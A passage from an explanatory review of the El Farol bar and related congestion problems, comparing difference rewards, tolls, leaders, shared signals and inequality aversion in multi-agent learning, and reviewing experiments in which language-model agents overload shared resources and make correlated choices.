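In their survey, Tumer and Wolpert write that subtracting an approximate average action almost always gives far better group rewards than removing the agent. The gap was smaller in the basic bar game, where subtracting the average action reached the best total and removing the agent gave results that Wolpert and Tumer call "quite good".

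### Leaders and followers

In the bar, one agent's choice affects the others only by changing their rewards a little. Wolpert and colleagues designed a separate experiment, described in the conference paper, to break this condition. They divided the agents into groups of three, a leader and two followers, and forced the followers to attend on the night their leader picked. The group reward was now the sum of the trios' values, each read from a table that listed a value for every combination of three nights, and no longer depended on crowding.

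The table included combinations that could never occur, such as a leader on Monday with both followers on Tuesday. These entries matter because the difference reward depends on what would have happened without the agent's action. If the calculation changes the leader's night but not the followers' nights, it uses the table's value for an impossible week.

Wolpert and Tumer give an example with two nights, 0 and 1. A trio is worth 1 if it goes on night 1 and nothing if it goes on night 0, so the leader should choose night 1. To calculate the difference reward, the designer replaces an agent's action with night 0. Suppose the table also gives a value of 3 to the impossible case in which the leader goes on night 0 and the followers go on night 1.

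| Leader's choice | Value of the trio | Reward if all three are moved to night 0 | Reward if only the leader is moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Night 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The difference reward favors night 1 if the calculation moves the whole trio, but night 0 if it moves only the leader. In the second case, the group does worse as the leader learns better. The proof that the difference reward is aligned requires the subtracted term to be independent of the agent's choice, but here that term depends on where the followers are, which the leader's choice determines.

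The remedy was to work out from the agents' behavior which of them were linked. After a set number of weeks, the program compared the nights agents had attended, put those whose choices were most closely correlated into groups of three, and recalculated the difference reward for each group as a unit. It used no information about which agents were leaders.

In the first set of 50 runs, Wolpert and colleagues used the worst table of values they could devise. Agents with the correct groups did well from the beginning. Agents with random groups started badly and got worse, doing little better than agents whose groups separated every leader from its followers. When the program regrouped them at week 500, the group reward jumped to the maximum. In the second set, the tables were random and the program regrouped the agents at week 2,000. Performance dipped for a while and then rose to the best level,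 whereas without regrouping it stopped changing.

The experiment shows that the difference reward can do serious harm when the designer is wrong about whom an agent influences. It is weaker evidence that the mistake is easy to repair, because the followers copied their leaders perfectly, which made the correlations as strong as possible, and the program was given the group size of three in advance. Where agents influence one another only partly, real influence would be harder to tell from coincidence, since two agents may attend on the same nights only because both have learned the same habit.

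### How far the experiments can be trusted

Wolpert and Tumer call their learner "extremely primitive" and say that they chose it for teaching purposes. The clearest reward has its greatest advantage with a weak learner, so a better learner might have made more of the team reward. The 1999 comparison also used the same settings for every reward. In the 2001 experiments, the difference rewards worked best at temperatures between 0.01 and 0.02, and the team reward between 0.1 and 0.2. A single cooling schedule can hardly have suited both, which may explain some of the thirtyfold gap in speed. But in 2001 Wolpert and Tumer tuned the temperature separately for each reward, and the team reward still did clearly worse. Nobody retested equal shares in this way, but tuning could not have fixed their results, because agents produce less when they learn better under equal shares.

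Later work with stronger learners still gives each agent credit for its own contribution. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) lists difference rewards among the established methods for training teams. *COSAC* (2026) used an estimate of each agent's effect to train teams of four small language models that answered science questions in turn. When the reward required the team to agree on the correct answer, COSAC's teams averaged a final reward of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for a rival method, although the margins of error overlapped.

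The bar experiments also supplied the group reward. The program had the formula for the value of a night, the capacity and the exact attendance, and no run tested what happens when any of these is wrong. The agents were also identical, so each one needed only a head count to calculate its difference reward. If some agents liked Fridays or minded crowds more than others, the harm done by an extra visitor would depend on who else was there, and each agent would need to know the other visitors' tastes.

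Compulsory attendance had a large effect on the best arrangement and almost none on the failure of equal shares. The 132 agents on the worthless night were there because the rules required them to attend. Suppose the agents could also stay home for a reward of zero. Under equal shares, a visitor always receives a positive reward, so all 168 would still go out and the week would still be worth about 3.08. Under the difference reward, the seventh visitor to any night would lose 0.027 by coming, and so would stay home. Six agents would attend each night, 126 would stay home, and the week would be worth 15.45 without a packed night.

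## Later simulations of changed rewards, prices and signals

Wolpert and colleagues compared their rewards using one simple learning method, identical agents and exact attendance figures. Later researchers changed the learning method, enlarged the population, linked the resources to one another and let some agents ignore the reward scheme. The difference reward still outperformed the selfish and team rewards in these tests, though it sometimes did not reach the best total. Other researchers kept the agents' goal selfish and added a price, a leader, a shared signal or a dislike of inequality.

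### Larger populations and a harder bar

*COllective INtelligence with Task Assignment* ('t Hoen and Bohte, 2003) first tests Q-learners in a game with as many tasks as agents, where a task is done if at least one agent picks it. In a large population, random choice completes about 63% of the tasks. Agents with a selfish reward got stuck at about 80%. Agents with the team reward reached 70% in a group of ten and about 65%, barely above chance, in larger groups. The difference reward led the agents to spread out, although this took longer as the population grew.

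't Hoen and Bohte used a version of the difference reward that is harsher than the definition. If two agents pick the same task, removing either one changes nothing, so each should receive zero. They instead penalized each agent by the full value of the task.

They then simulated a bar with seven nights. With n agents, each night pays 1 to each of its first n/7 visitors, but only if at least n/7 come. With 343 agents, a night with 48 visitors is worth nothing and a night with 49 is worth 49, so only an even spread earns the full value. The difference reward worked well with 49 agents but stalled with 343, and 150,000 rounds of learning did not help.

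't Hoen and Bohte attributed part of the problem to symmetry. When several agents compete for one place, they all receive the same penalty and may all leave, although one of them should stay. They therefore picked one agent as the winner, either at random or as the one most inclined to take that action, and penalized only the rest. This worked in the large game only after they had also raised the learning rate to 10, when 1 is the usual maximum, or slightly raised the reward for attending. They concede that such adjustments go beyond a straightforward use of the theory.

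Penalties for the losers mattered as well as rewards for the winners. In the game with 49 agents, performance levelled off at 80% of the full value after 30,000 rounds under a selfish reward that went to a single winner, with no penalty for the losers.

### A disputed result on the beach

The beach problem applies the formula of the seven-night game to six sections of beach. A section with x visitors is worth x · exp(−x/6). A hundred agents start out evenly spread and may move to a neighbouring section up to five times. The best total is 11.04, with six agents on each of five sections and 70 on the sixth, while an even spread yields 6.22. The selfish reward gives each visitor the whole value of the section, not a share of it, but agents still gain by leaving a packed section for a pleasant one.

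In *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems*, Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) found that the difference reward beat the selfish and team rewards but reached the best total only if agents had 15 or more moves. They proposed a grouped reward, with which agents learned faster. The designer sorts the sections into groups, and an agent receives its section's value unless the section is overcrowded. If it is, the agent receives a penalty equal to the value its whole group would have as one large section. The first surplus visitor brings a penalty of about 2 in a group of one section and about 11 in a group of five, so agents overcrowd the smallest group.

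Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017), in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the beach experiment over 50 trials and could not confirm the ranking. Their difference reward reached the best total within the same five moves, level with the best groupings. They also found an error in the 2016 formula, which subtracted x · exp(−(x − 1)/6) instead of (x − 1) · exp(−(x − 1)/6). With this error, the reward equals −0.18 times the section's value, so it punishes agents most on a section filled exactly to capacity. Malialis and colleagues' paper as posted in 2019 prints the correct formula and still reports the weaker result, so it is unclear whether their program contained the error.

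Another weakness of the grouped reward is that it worked perfectly only when one group contained a single section, so the designer had to decide in advance which section to sacrifice. Rădulescu and colleagues tested a road network in which the right sacrifice is not obvious. In it, 50 agents travel from A to D through B, through C, or through B and then C, so the paths share roads. Each road is worth x · exp(−x/5) with x cars on it. The best arrangement, worth 5.22, sends 42 agents down one path and four down each of the others, and leaves no road exactly at its capacity of five. The difference reward found this optimum, but none of the groupings did. One grouping did worse than the selfish and team rewards, yet it was among the best when the researchers changed the formula for the value of a road.

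### Agents outside the scheme

Malialis and colleagues simulated 500 cars choosing among nine lanes and made a quarter of the drivers stay in their first lane whatever happened, so rewards could not affect their choices. Performance changed little under either the difference reward or the grouped reward. When two accidents halved the capacity of two lanes in the middle of a run, performance under the difference reward again fell only slightly.

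Those cars were simple Q-learners on an abstract motorway. Recent studies put learning vehicles on street networks alongside simulated human drivers, rewarding each vehicle for a short travel time and penalising it for the delay it causes others. This is the difference reward expressed as an economic charge. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) found that adding this penalty brings the system to the optimum faster on a two-route network.

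*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) simulated traffic on the real road networks of Ingolstadt and Provins. In Ingolstadt, 40% of the vehicles were autonomous. Their selfish routing lengthened the other vehicles' travel times by 1.7%, and the social term cut this increase to 1.1%. The autonomous vehicles also arrived sooner with the social term than under selfish routing. The social term removed about a third of the harm, a much smaller effect than in the bar, but the bar was four times over capacity and every agent in it received the new reward. To save computation on larger networks, the study calculates the social term only for the vehicles whose choices affect traffic most.

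### Estimating the world without the agent

In the bar problem, removing an agent from the calculation means subtracting one from a single night's attendance. Malialis and colleagues note that this works whenever the learning agents are the users of the resource. In some problems, such as air traffic management, they are not, and someone has to estimate what would have happened without a given learner. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit, describes two ways to do this, which are to rerun the environment with a default action in place of the agent's own or to approximate the outcome with a model.

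A model learns from past weeks to predict the group reward from the agents' choices. To compute one agent's reward, the program uses the model to estimate what the group reward would have been if that agent had done something else, then subtracts this estimate from the actual group reward. If the estimate depends only on the other agents' choices, its error is the same whichever night the agent picks, so an inaccurate model makes the reward noisier but leaves it aligned with the group reward.

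The danger is greater if the model estimates only the agent's own night, because the error can then differ from night to night. For example, a night with eight visitors and a capacity of six is worth 2.109, and would be worth 2.180 without the agent, so the difference reward is −0.071. If the model underestimates the second value by 5%, the reward becomes +0.038, and the agent learns to stay on a night it should leave.

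Rerunning events with one action changed removes the need to model what would have happened, but this is rarely possible outside a simulation. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) observes that resetting a physical environment is costly or impossible, and that designers of language model teams inherited from that setting the habit of estimating. Because these teams work through text, a program can return to any point in the record, substitute a different message and let the team continue. There are too many possible messages to list, so the method samples some and compares them with the message actually sent, which is similar to the aristocrat utility.

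*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a simpler method, which credits an agent with the change in the team's result when its contribution is removed and the rest is kept fixed. Under a shared reward, an agent that adds nothing receives as much credit as the one that did the work, whereas this method gives it none. The method does not work for the agent that writes the final answer, because the team has no result without it. That agent's reward instead combines the team's result with the result the agent gets working alone.

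Some designers have no formula for the group reward. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) trained a reward model from data for a game in which five agents gather apples that regrow more slowly where few are left. The trained model gave less reward for picking an apple where apples were scarce, so it had learned part of the penalty for overuse that a designer would otherwise have had to write down.

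*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) starts from a shared team reward and adds guidance towards a state known to be good, without working out what each agent contributed. In its test game, that state spreads the load over N resources in proportion to their capacities, which suits a game where the penalty at each resource grows with the square of its load. In the seven-night game with 168 agents, the same rule would put 24 visitors on each night, which is the arrangement selfish agents reach without guidance.

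### A bar that sets its own price

Nobody can change customers' tastes, so the usual remedy is to charge a price. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with two roads. The first always costs a driver 1, and the second costs the fraction of traffic using it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, so each has a cost of 1. A toll on the second road equal to that fraction sends half of them to the first road and lowers the average cost, not counting the toll, to 0.75.

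In June 2026, Polenakis and colleagues proposed letting the bar choose the price. Each week the bar sets a discount based on past attendance and takings, the customers decide whether to come, and both sides learn from the result. The paper presents a model without experiments. Polenakis and colleagues assume that learning converges, and they say that nobody has checked the model's predictions against data from real venues. They also warn that a bar with market power may charge high prices and settle for fewer visitors, and that high prices shut out people with less to spend.

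Polenakis and colleagues followed with simulations in August. They paired each of four types of customer, ten at a time, with each of four types of bar, ran every pairing for up to 1,000 rounds and averaged the results over ten repetitions. One type of bar charged the fixed price of 10 that had driven some learners away. The table shows four of the 16 pairings, with the customers' joint gain per round in the last column. The Bayesian customers estimate from experience how likely each of the others is to come.

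| Customers | How the bar sets its price | Average price | Attendance | Bar's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret learners | Fixed | 10.00 | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| No-regret learners | Q-learning | 6.13 | 8.56 | 48.96 | −6.84 |
| Bayesian | Fixed | 10.00 | 2.42 | 22.46 | −9.37 |
| Bayesian | Demand forecast | 2.32 | 4.99 | 8.69 | 32.81 |

The learning bar in the second row turned an empty room into a nearly full one and had the highest combined welfare of all 16 pairings, 42.12. Its profit rose from 15.9 after ten rounds to 36.0 after 100 and 49.0 after 1,000, which is more than the combined welfare, while the customers' gain fell from 28.0 to 10.8 and then below zero. In the last row the combined welfare is almost the same, at 41.50, but most of it goes to the customers, because the forecasting bar let its price drift down until it earned less than half of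 what a fixed price would have brought in. Attendance and total welfare therefore don't show whether a price has helped the customers. The figures are rough, because there were ten repetitions and results varied widely in some pairings.

A price set by an authority that cares about everyone's total reward would have a different effect. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) simulated an agent that could hurry and pollute, go slowly, or take a detour that cleaned up pollution but lowered its own reward. When the agent learned only from its own reward, the result was inefficient, and simple payments from the party harmed by the pollution corrected this. Polenakis and colleagues also report that three kinds of learner settled on fair and efficient outcomes in Farago and colleagues' redesigned version of the bar problem.

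*From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) analyzes a toll based on the harm done in the current state rather than the harm at the best state. The difference reward is also based on the current state. To set such a toll, the planner must observe how the whole population has divided itself. Even then, the population can settle at an equilibrium that is not the best one, like the 84 agents stuck at 12 a night.

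### Followers and their leaders

In Oh and Smith's method, "A Few Good Agents", each of 100 agents chooses whether to act alone, lead, or follow one of up to four leaders it knows, and keeps whichever role has brought it the highest reward. A leader predicts attendance from past weeks and limits how many of its followers go. Despite the method's name, no agent is designed to be altruistic.

Suppose a leader's group has 40 members, including the leader, and the leader expects 70 people at a bar with room for 60. The leader assumes that 42 of the 70 will come from the 60 people outside the group, in proportion to their numbers, and so admits 18 members, chosen at random with equal chances. If the leader expects 60 people or fewer, it admits 24.

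At the randomized equilibrium, Oh and Smith's agents earned an average of 0.007 a night, against a possible 0.600. With leaders, the population came very close to the best result in Arthur's original game. It kept most of that gain when agents saw the attendance only on nights they went out and when newcomers gradually replaced old members. When one or two agents were replaced every night, more agents acted alone and the gain shrank, though earnings stayed well above those at the randomized equilibrium.

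The success is partly due to a limit on what the agents could learn. The leader's formula never gives a follower more than a 60% chance of going, and an agent acting alone keeps its previous policy. No agent could therefore learn that going every night is the most profitable choice when others keep the bar below capacity. Agents that could learn this might undermine the leaders.

In other designs, some agents do sacrifice their own payoff. Polenakis and colleagues describe a simulation by Hercog and Fogarty (2001) in which one such "vacillating agent" emerged and steadied attendance for everyone else. Oh and Smith point out that if a designer controls a few agents and uses them to make room, the selfish agents have no reason to share the burden and will exploit them indefinitely.

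### A signal that means nothing

Agents can also take turns without a leader if they all see the same repeating signal. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, tested this in a simulated fishery. Between 2 and 64 agents decided at each step how hard to fish, and each saw only its own previous effort and catch. The researchers did not change the rewards but added one input, a number that ran through a fixed cycle and was unrelated to the fishery.

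In one run with four agents and a signal that cycled through four numbers, two agents learned to fish on the first and third numbers and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, all four fished at every step at about 40% effort. In a run with two agents and three numbers, the agents took turns fishing on the first two numbers and both rested on the third, which may have let the fish stock recover.

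Across all the settings, the signal raised the total catch by 258% on average and by 3,306% at most. The largest gains came where fish were scarce, and some were that large only because the agents without a signal had wiped out the stock. Where fish were plentiful, the gain fell below 10%. The cycle length did not have to match the number of agents, since a population of 32 also benefited from cycles of 16, 23, 41 and 48. The result did depend on the learning algorithm, as agents trained with a second one, DDPG, did not learn to fish sustainably with or without the signal.

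A calendar could do the same for Arthur's bar. If 100 people form five groups of 20 and three groups go each week on a five-week rota, 60 people attend each week and everyone goes three weeks in five. As with the lottery, no one gains by breaking the rota. The fishery results suggest that learners can find such conventions unaided, but learners in the fishery have a reason for restraint that bar-goers lack, because overfishing today reduces everyone's catch tomorrow, including their own.

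### Agents that dislike inequality

Agents that dislike the unfairness of having 60 regulars and 40 outsiders might share the places without being told to. Oh and Smith describe earlier learning agents built on a "homo egualis" principle, which judges each agent by both its own score and that of the worst-off agent. These agents alternate among unfair equilibria, so the groups take turns getting the better deal. The method assumes that every agent can see how well the others are doing.

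Chen and Gostoli relaxed that requirement by placing their agents in a social network, where each one looks only at its neighbours. In their simulations, the network alone could produce what they call a "good society", in which the bar is exactly full and its places are well distributed. Adding some agents averse to inequality could guarantee this outcome. Like the difference reward, this aversion changes what agents want, but it concerns how the benefits are divided and requires no formula for the total.

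### What each remedy requires

The table compares the remedies by what they demand and what they delivered where researchers tested them.

| Remedy | What the designer must know | What agents must observe | Efficient? | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | The formula for the total, or a model of it | Only their own reward | Usually, though it stalled in one game with 343 agents | No, most agents get a worthless night |
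| Grouped reward | Capacities, and which resource to sacrifice | Only their own reward | Only with the right groups | No |
| Price set by the bar | Past attendance and takings | The price and some past crowds | In some pairings | One price for all, but the bar may keep the gains |
| Leaders and followers | The capacity | Their own payoffs and a leader's advice | Nearly, in the one-bar game | Yes within a group, over time |
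| Shared signal | Nothing about the resource | The signal and their own results | Far better than without it when fish were scarce | High fairness in the fishery |
| Dislike of inequality | How strongly agents should mind | Neighbours' or everyone's results | Yes, in the one-bar game | Yes |

The last three remedies don't change the bar's payoffs, so leaders and calendars have the same limit as the lottery. Selfish agents would follow them in the one-bar game, but would leave the packed night in the seven-night game with 168 agents. A strong enough dislike of inequality might keep those agents on the packed night, but it could also pull the group towards an equal and wasteful 24 visitors a night.

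## Experiments with language model agents

In the simulations described so far, researchers wrote the rule by which each agent learned. Language model agents have no such rule, and nobody retrains the model between rounds, so an agent can adapt only by reading the record of earlier rounds in its next prompt. Its training on human text also shapes how it reasons.

Most of these experiments date from 2026, and the agents usually did worse than the coin-flip baseline. Developers have since released stronger models than any tested.

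### Slightly too many visitors

*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, included the bar among its eight games. The researchers had ten copies of one model play 20 rounds and repeated each game five times. The bar had room for six. An agent scored 10 for going when the bar wasn't crowded, 0 for going when it was, and 5 for staying home. In the detailed run with GPT-3.5, the agents mostly reacted to the previous round, and attendance kept fluctuating.

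Huang and colleagues treat going with a probability of 60% as the optimal strategy and write that the game has no equilibrium without randomizing. It does have one, in which six players always go and four always stay home. Ten players who all go 60% of the time get only about 3.5% of the possible gain over staying home, so a model can come close to the 60% strategy and still benefit little from the bar.

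Takata and colleagues described the bar in their prompt and told agents inside whether it was comfortable, but they stated no payoffs and set no task. The 20 GPT-4o agents went to the bar anyway, often after gathering in groups and inviting one another. In all ten runs of 1,000 steps, the number inside settled slightly above the threshold of 12, so the bar was usually mildly overcrowded.

Takata and colleagues interpret this as satisficing, or settling for a good enough outcome. Crowding affected the agents inside, who chose to stay where they were 76.5% of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when it was not. One agent repeatedly left to make room for others. Agents outside stayed put more often when the bar was crowded, which Takata and colleagues read as waiting. This evidence is weaker, because those agents received no report on the crowd and could not exchange messages with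 anyone inside. The study's result is hard to compare with those from the weekly game because it has no coin-flip baseline and its agents came and went continuously.

### Overload with three or four agents

Mori and Johnson also had agents choose simultaneously, and measured overload, the share of rounds in which attendance exceeded capacity. They ran 43 games of 30 to 100 rounds, with 154 agents in all. Each agent's goal was to win as many rounds as possible, but it did not know that the other players were also language models. Each agent also received one of six personality descriptions, one of them neutral.

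In some games, all the agents had the same personality. The table shows the results for larger models, with three agents and a capacity of one.

| How the agents chose | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious, preferring to avoid crowds | 25.0% |
| Coin-flip baseline, going one time in three | 25.9% |
| Tossing a fair coin | 50.0% |
| Contrarian, doing the opposite of most people | 70.0% |
| Expecting recent patterns to continue | 81.0% |
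| Optimistic that the bar will have room | 89.0% |

The cautious agents did about as well as the baseline, and the difference is well within chance. The contrarians did badly because, after a run of crowded rounds, each expected the others to stay away, so they all went.

The baseline is demanding because it serves a different goal from the one the agents had. Mori and Johnson's payoffs also reward staying home from a crowd. With three agents and a capacity of one, an agent who goes wins if neither of the others goes, and an agent who stays home wins if both others go. Selfish players who randomize are therefore indifferent between going and staying home when each goes half the time, which overloads the resource in 50% of rounds. The group earns the same total whether one agent goes, which fills the resource exactly, or two go, which overloads it, because there is one winner in both cases: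 the agent who went alone or the agent who stayed home alone.

Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the probability with the highest expected payoff differs from the one in their baseline. They chose the baseline because they were interested in systems such as power grids, where overload is dangerous. The agents failed by that standard, partly because of what they had been told to maximize.

Mori and Johnson also sorted the 154 agents by behavior into three groups, which they call tribes.

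| Group | Share of agents | Rounds in which a typical agent went | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | The resource was overloaded |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | The agent often got what it wanted |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | Long stretches with nothing, 73.5 rounds on average at worst |

No group behaved like the coin-flip baseline, with moderate demand and a regular supply. The "tribes" are statistical clusters of agents that behaved similarly, not alliances, because the agents could not communicate or identify one another.

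### Larger models

In the result that drew most attention, larger models overloaded the resource more often than smaller ones. In games with four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Agents choosing by coin flip would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

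With these payoffs, in the equilibrium where all four selfish players randomize, each goes about 65% of the time and they overload the resource in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this prediction, while the larger ones were well above it.

Mori and Johnson caution that the 43 games varied the number of agents, capacity, model size, personalities and method of adding randomness at the same time. The larger models may have had a different mix of personalities, and the table above shows how much that can matter. They report no confidence intervals or significance tests for the comparison.

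The 72.5% overload rate is hard to reconcile with another of their figures. They write that 19 of the 20 agents in their four-player experiments with large models belonged to the aggressive group, whose members took part in an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. A round is overloaded only if at least three of the four agents go, so if 72.5% of rounds are overloaded, the average agent takes part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Both figures can be right only if the 72.5% comes largely from other games.

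Huang and colleagues' benchmark provides some independent support. In two model families, the larger versions scored worse than the smallest version on the bar game but better across all eight games.

| Model | Bar game | All eight games |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 75.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 59.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 20.5 | 61.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.8 | 43.4 |
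| Mixtral 8x22B | 39.3 | 62.4 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. OpenAI's models did not follow the pattern as neatly. GPT-3.5 scored 68.7 and GPT-4 Turbo 23.0, but the later GPT-4o scored 70.0. Some scores varied widely between runs, including those of GPT-4o and the largest Llama model. Size is therefore a poor predictor on its own, and a model that is better at games in general is not always better at this one.

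### What a stronger model is worth

In those experiments, the agents in each group came from models of the same size class. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) mixed stronger and weaker agents to study how the value of a better model changes as more players use it. The agents played a minority game, where the side with fewer agents wins.

Their theory begins with a weakness in the crowd. After a given history, a weaker agent chooses one side, the crowd's side, with probability ½ + ε. A stronger agent detects this lean and picks the opposite side with probability q. Let f be the share of stronger agents, and count each choice of the crowd's side as +1 and each choice of the other side as −1. The average weaker agent then contributes

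(½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε

and the average stronger agent contributes −q + (1 − q) = −(2q − 1). The average over the whole population is

D = (1 − f) · 2ε − f · (2q − 1)

While D is positive, most agents are on the crowd's side, so the stronger agents tend to win on the other one. When D is negative, the stronger agents have become the majority themselves. The balance tips where D = 0, which gives the threshold share

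f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Chong and colleagues illustrate this with ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, so weaker agents choose one option 60% of the time and stronger agents choose the other 80% of the time. The threshold is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. The table shows the expected choices of 100 such agents and the theoretical average payoffs for a very large population, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| Stronger agents | On the crowd's side | On the other side | Payoff of a stronger agent | Payoff of a weaker agent |
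|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 44 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | Threshold | Threshold |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

The loss in the last row assumes herding, in which every stronger agent applies the same rule regardless of how many others do. If the stronger agents could split between the sides, they would keep an advantage over the weaker ones of up to 2ε/f, or 0.4 when they make up half the population. Even then, reliability beyond the threshold would not increase this advantage, because the winning side has a limited number of places.

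Chong and colleagues then tested 11 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro on a low reasoning setting as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. Each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own recent record. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and they discarded the first 50.

| Stronger agents out of 11 | Payoff of a stronger agent | Payoff of a weaker agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
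| 0 | | −0.26 | |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| 11 | −0.40 | | |

Small mismatches in the last column come from rounding. Eleven agents tossing fair coins would average −0.25, and the best possible average is −0.09, because at least six of the 11 must lose each round. The weaker models on their own did about as well as coin tosses, while a population made up entirely of the stronger model did much worse.

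A single stronger agent did slightly better than the weaker agents, but six stronger agents did much worse than the weaker ones, as expected from herding. Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737 from the play of the weaker agents alone and of the single stronger agent. These estimates give a threshold of 0.14, close to the measured 0.13.

This agreement is less convincing than it looks. The pilot tested one pair of models with one prompt and one to three runs per setting, and the predicted threshold has a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.25. The lone agent's advantage of 0.11 is smaller than its standard error of 0.13. Chong and colleagues also calculated that six stronger agents sharing a rule unrelated to the crowd would still lose, by 0.28, because six agents out of 11 are the majority whichever side they pick. The observed loss is therefore good evidence that the stronger agents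 acted alike, but weak evidence that they had worked out what the others would do.

### Scarce and plentiful capacity

Whether more elaborate agents do harm may depend on how much of the resource there is. Johnson tested this in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), with seven agents and capacities from one to six. The agents ran six very small, old models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters; two agents ran the same model. Johnson chose small models because they resemble software that could run on a car or a medical device without an internet connection.

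These agents do not read a description of the game. Each model receives recent attendance as a string of digits and predicts the next digit, which gives a probability for each possible attendance. A separate program adds up the probabilities of all attendances that fit within the capacity. Call the sum m. Each agent also has a disposition d between 0 and 1, and it goes with probability

d · m + (1 − d) · (1 − m)

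An agent with d = 1 follows its model's forecast, and an agent with d = 0 does the opposite. If the model gives a 70% chance of room at the bar, the first goes with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. In some versions, d changes as the agent wins or loses, which is the only learning in the experiment. The payoffs are the same as Mori and Johnson's.

Johnson compared five populations: agents that flip coins as in the baseline, identical models that learn, different models that do not learn, different models that learn, and different models that learn and also form groups with agents of similar disposition. When capacity was below about half the population, the coin-flippers had the lowest overload and the identical learners the highest. Above about half, the last two populations had almost no overload. Runs with 11 and 15 agents showed the same crossover.

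Johnson explains the crossover by the size of the groups that form. The agents typically split into two opposing factions of three and one loner. A faction of three that moves together overloads a resource with a capacity of one or two, but fits within a capacity of four. Grouping reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when the capacity was two, because it stopped six or seven agents from moving together. When capacity was plentiful, grouping made overload slightly worse.

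The coin-flip baseline uses both the capacity and the population, so Johnson's advice to use "identical cheap firmware" when capacity is scarce assumes somebody has built both numbers into the device. Diversity raised overload only in comparison with those coin-flippers. Among agents that learn, a mix of different models overloaded a scarce resource less than identical models did.

Overload also does not measure unused capacity. When capacity was plentiful, the grouped agents still sent only three or four of the seven, leaving places empty. Coin-flippers would fill the resource on average, but would overload it in about 34% to 36% of rounds when the capacity is four or more. Which is better depends on how bad an empty place is compared with an overload.

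Johnson also reports that some agents benefited when the system failed. With a capacity of one, the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Only agents that stay away win an overloaded round, so these agents earned most of their points by staying away while others overloaded the resource.

### Agents that reason alike

Agents that use the same model, or models trained in similar ways, tend to draw the same conclusion from the same attendance record. This would help in most group tasks, but at the bar, as Arthur pointed out, a prediction that everyone shares turns out wrong. If all the agents expect a small crowd, they all go, and if they all expect a large one, they all stay home. A better argument for either prediction only makes more agents act on it.

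Mori and Johnson express the effect through the variance of attendance. If N agents each go with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, then

variance = N · p(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

When agents choose independently, ρ is zero and the formula gives the coin-flip variance. For Arthur's 100 people and p = 0.6, the standard deviation is then 4.9. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to 6.9, and one of 0.1 raises it to 16.2. The multiplier grows with N, so a correlation too small to notice between two agents can cause large swings in attendance among 100.

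Chong and colleagues measured this correlation. It was close to zero among weaker agents and between 0.22 and 0.25 among two, three or six stronger agents. It was 0.16 in the population of 11 stronger agents. For that population, the formula predicts a variance 2.6 times the coin-flip level, and they observed this value.

If every agent is too eager to go, the bar will also be crowded most weeks, even if their choices are uncorrelated. This seems to explain much of the overload in Mori and Johnson's experiments. At least three agents go in an overloaded round, so overload in 72.5% of rounds means an average attendance of at least about 2.2 at a resource with room for two. Correlation alone cannot raise the average. In the games where all agents had the same personality, the correlations between their choices were small, even among the optimists, who overloaded the resource 89% of the time.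 The variance formula does not capture this strong shared tendency to go.

Copies of a language model also seem to have trouble choosing differently from each other in simpler games. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes games that reward players for giving the same answer from games that reward them for giving different ones. Chong and colleagues report an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues that paired each of 16 models with a copy of itself. When the players were rewarded for differing, the copies gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model do well when both benefit from the same choice and badly when they must choose differently. Knowing that the other player is a copy doesn't help them choose differently, because it gives neither a reason to be the one who gives way.

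Chong and colleagues also cite Ross and colleagues, who found that the choices of different language models become more correlated as the models become more capable. If that holds in the bar problem, buying agents from different developers would offer less protection against correlated choices as models improve.

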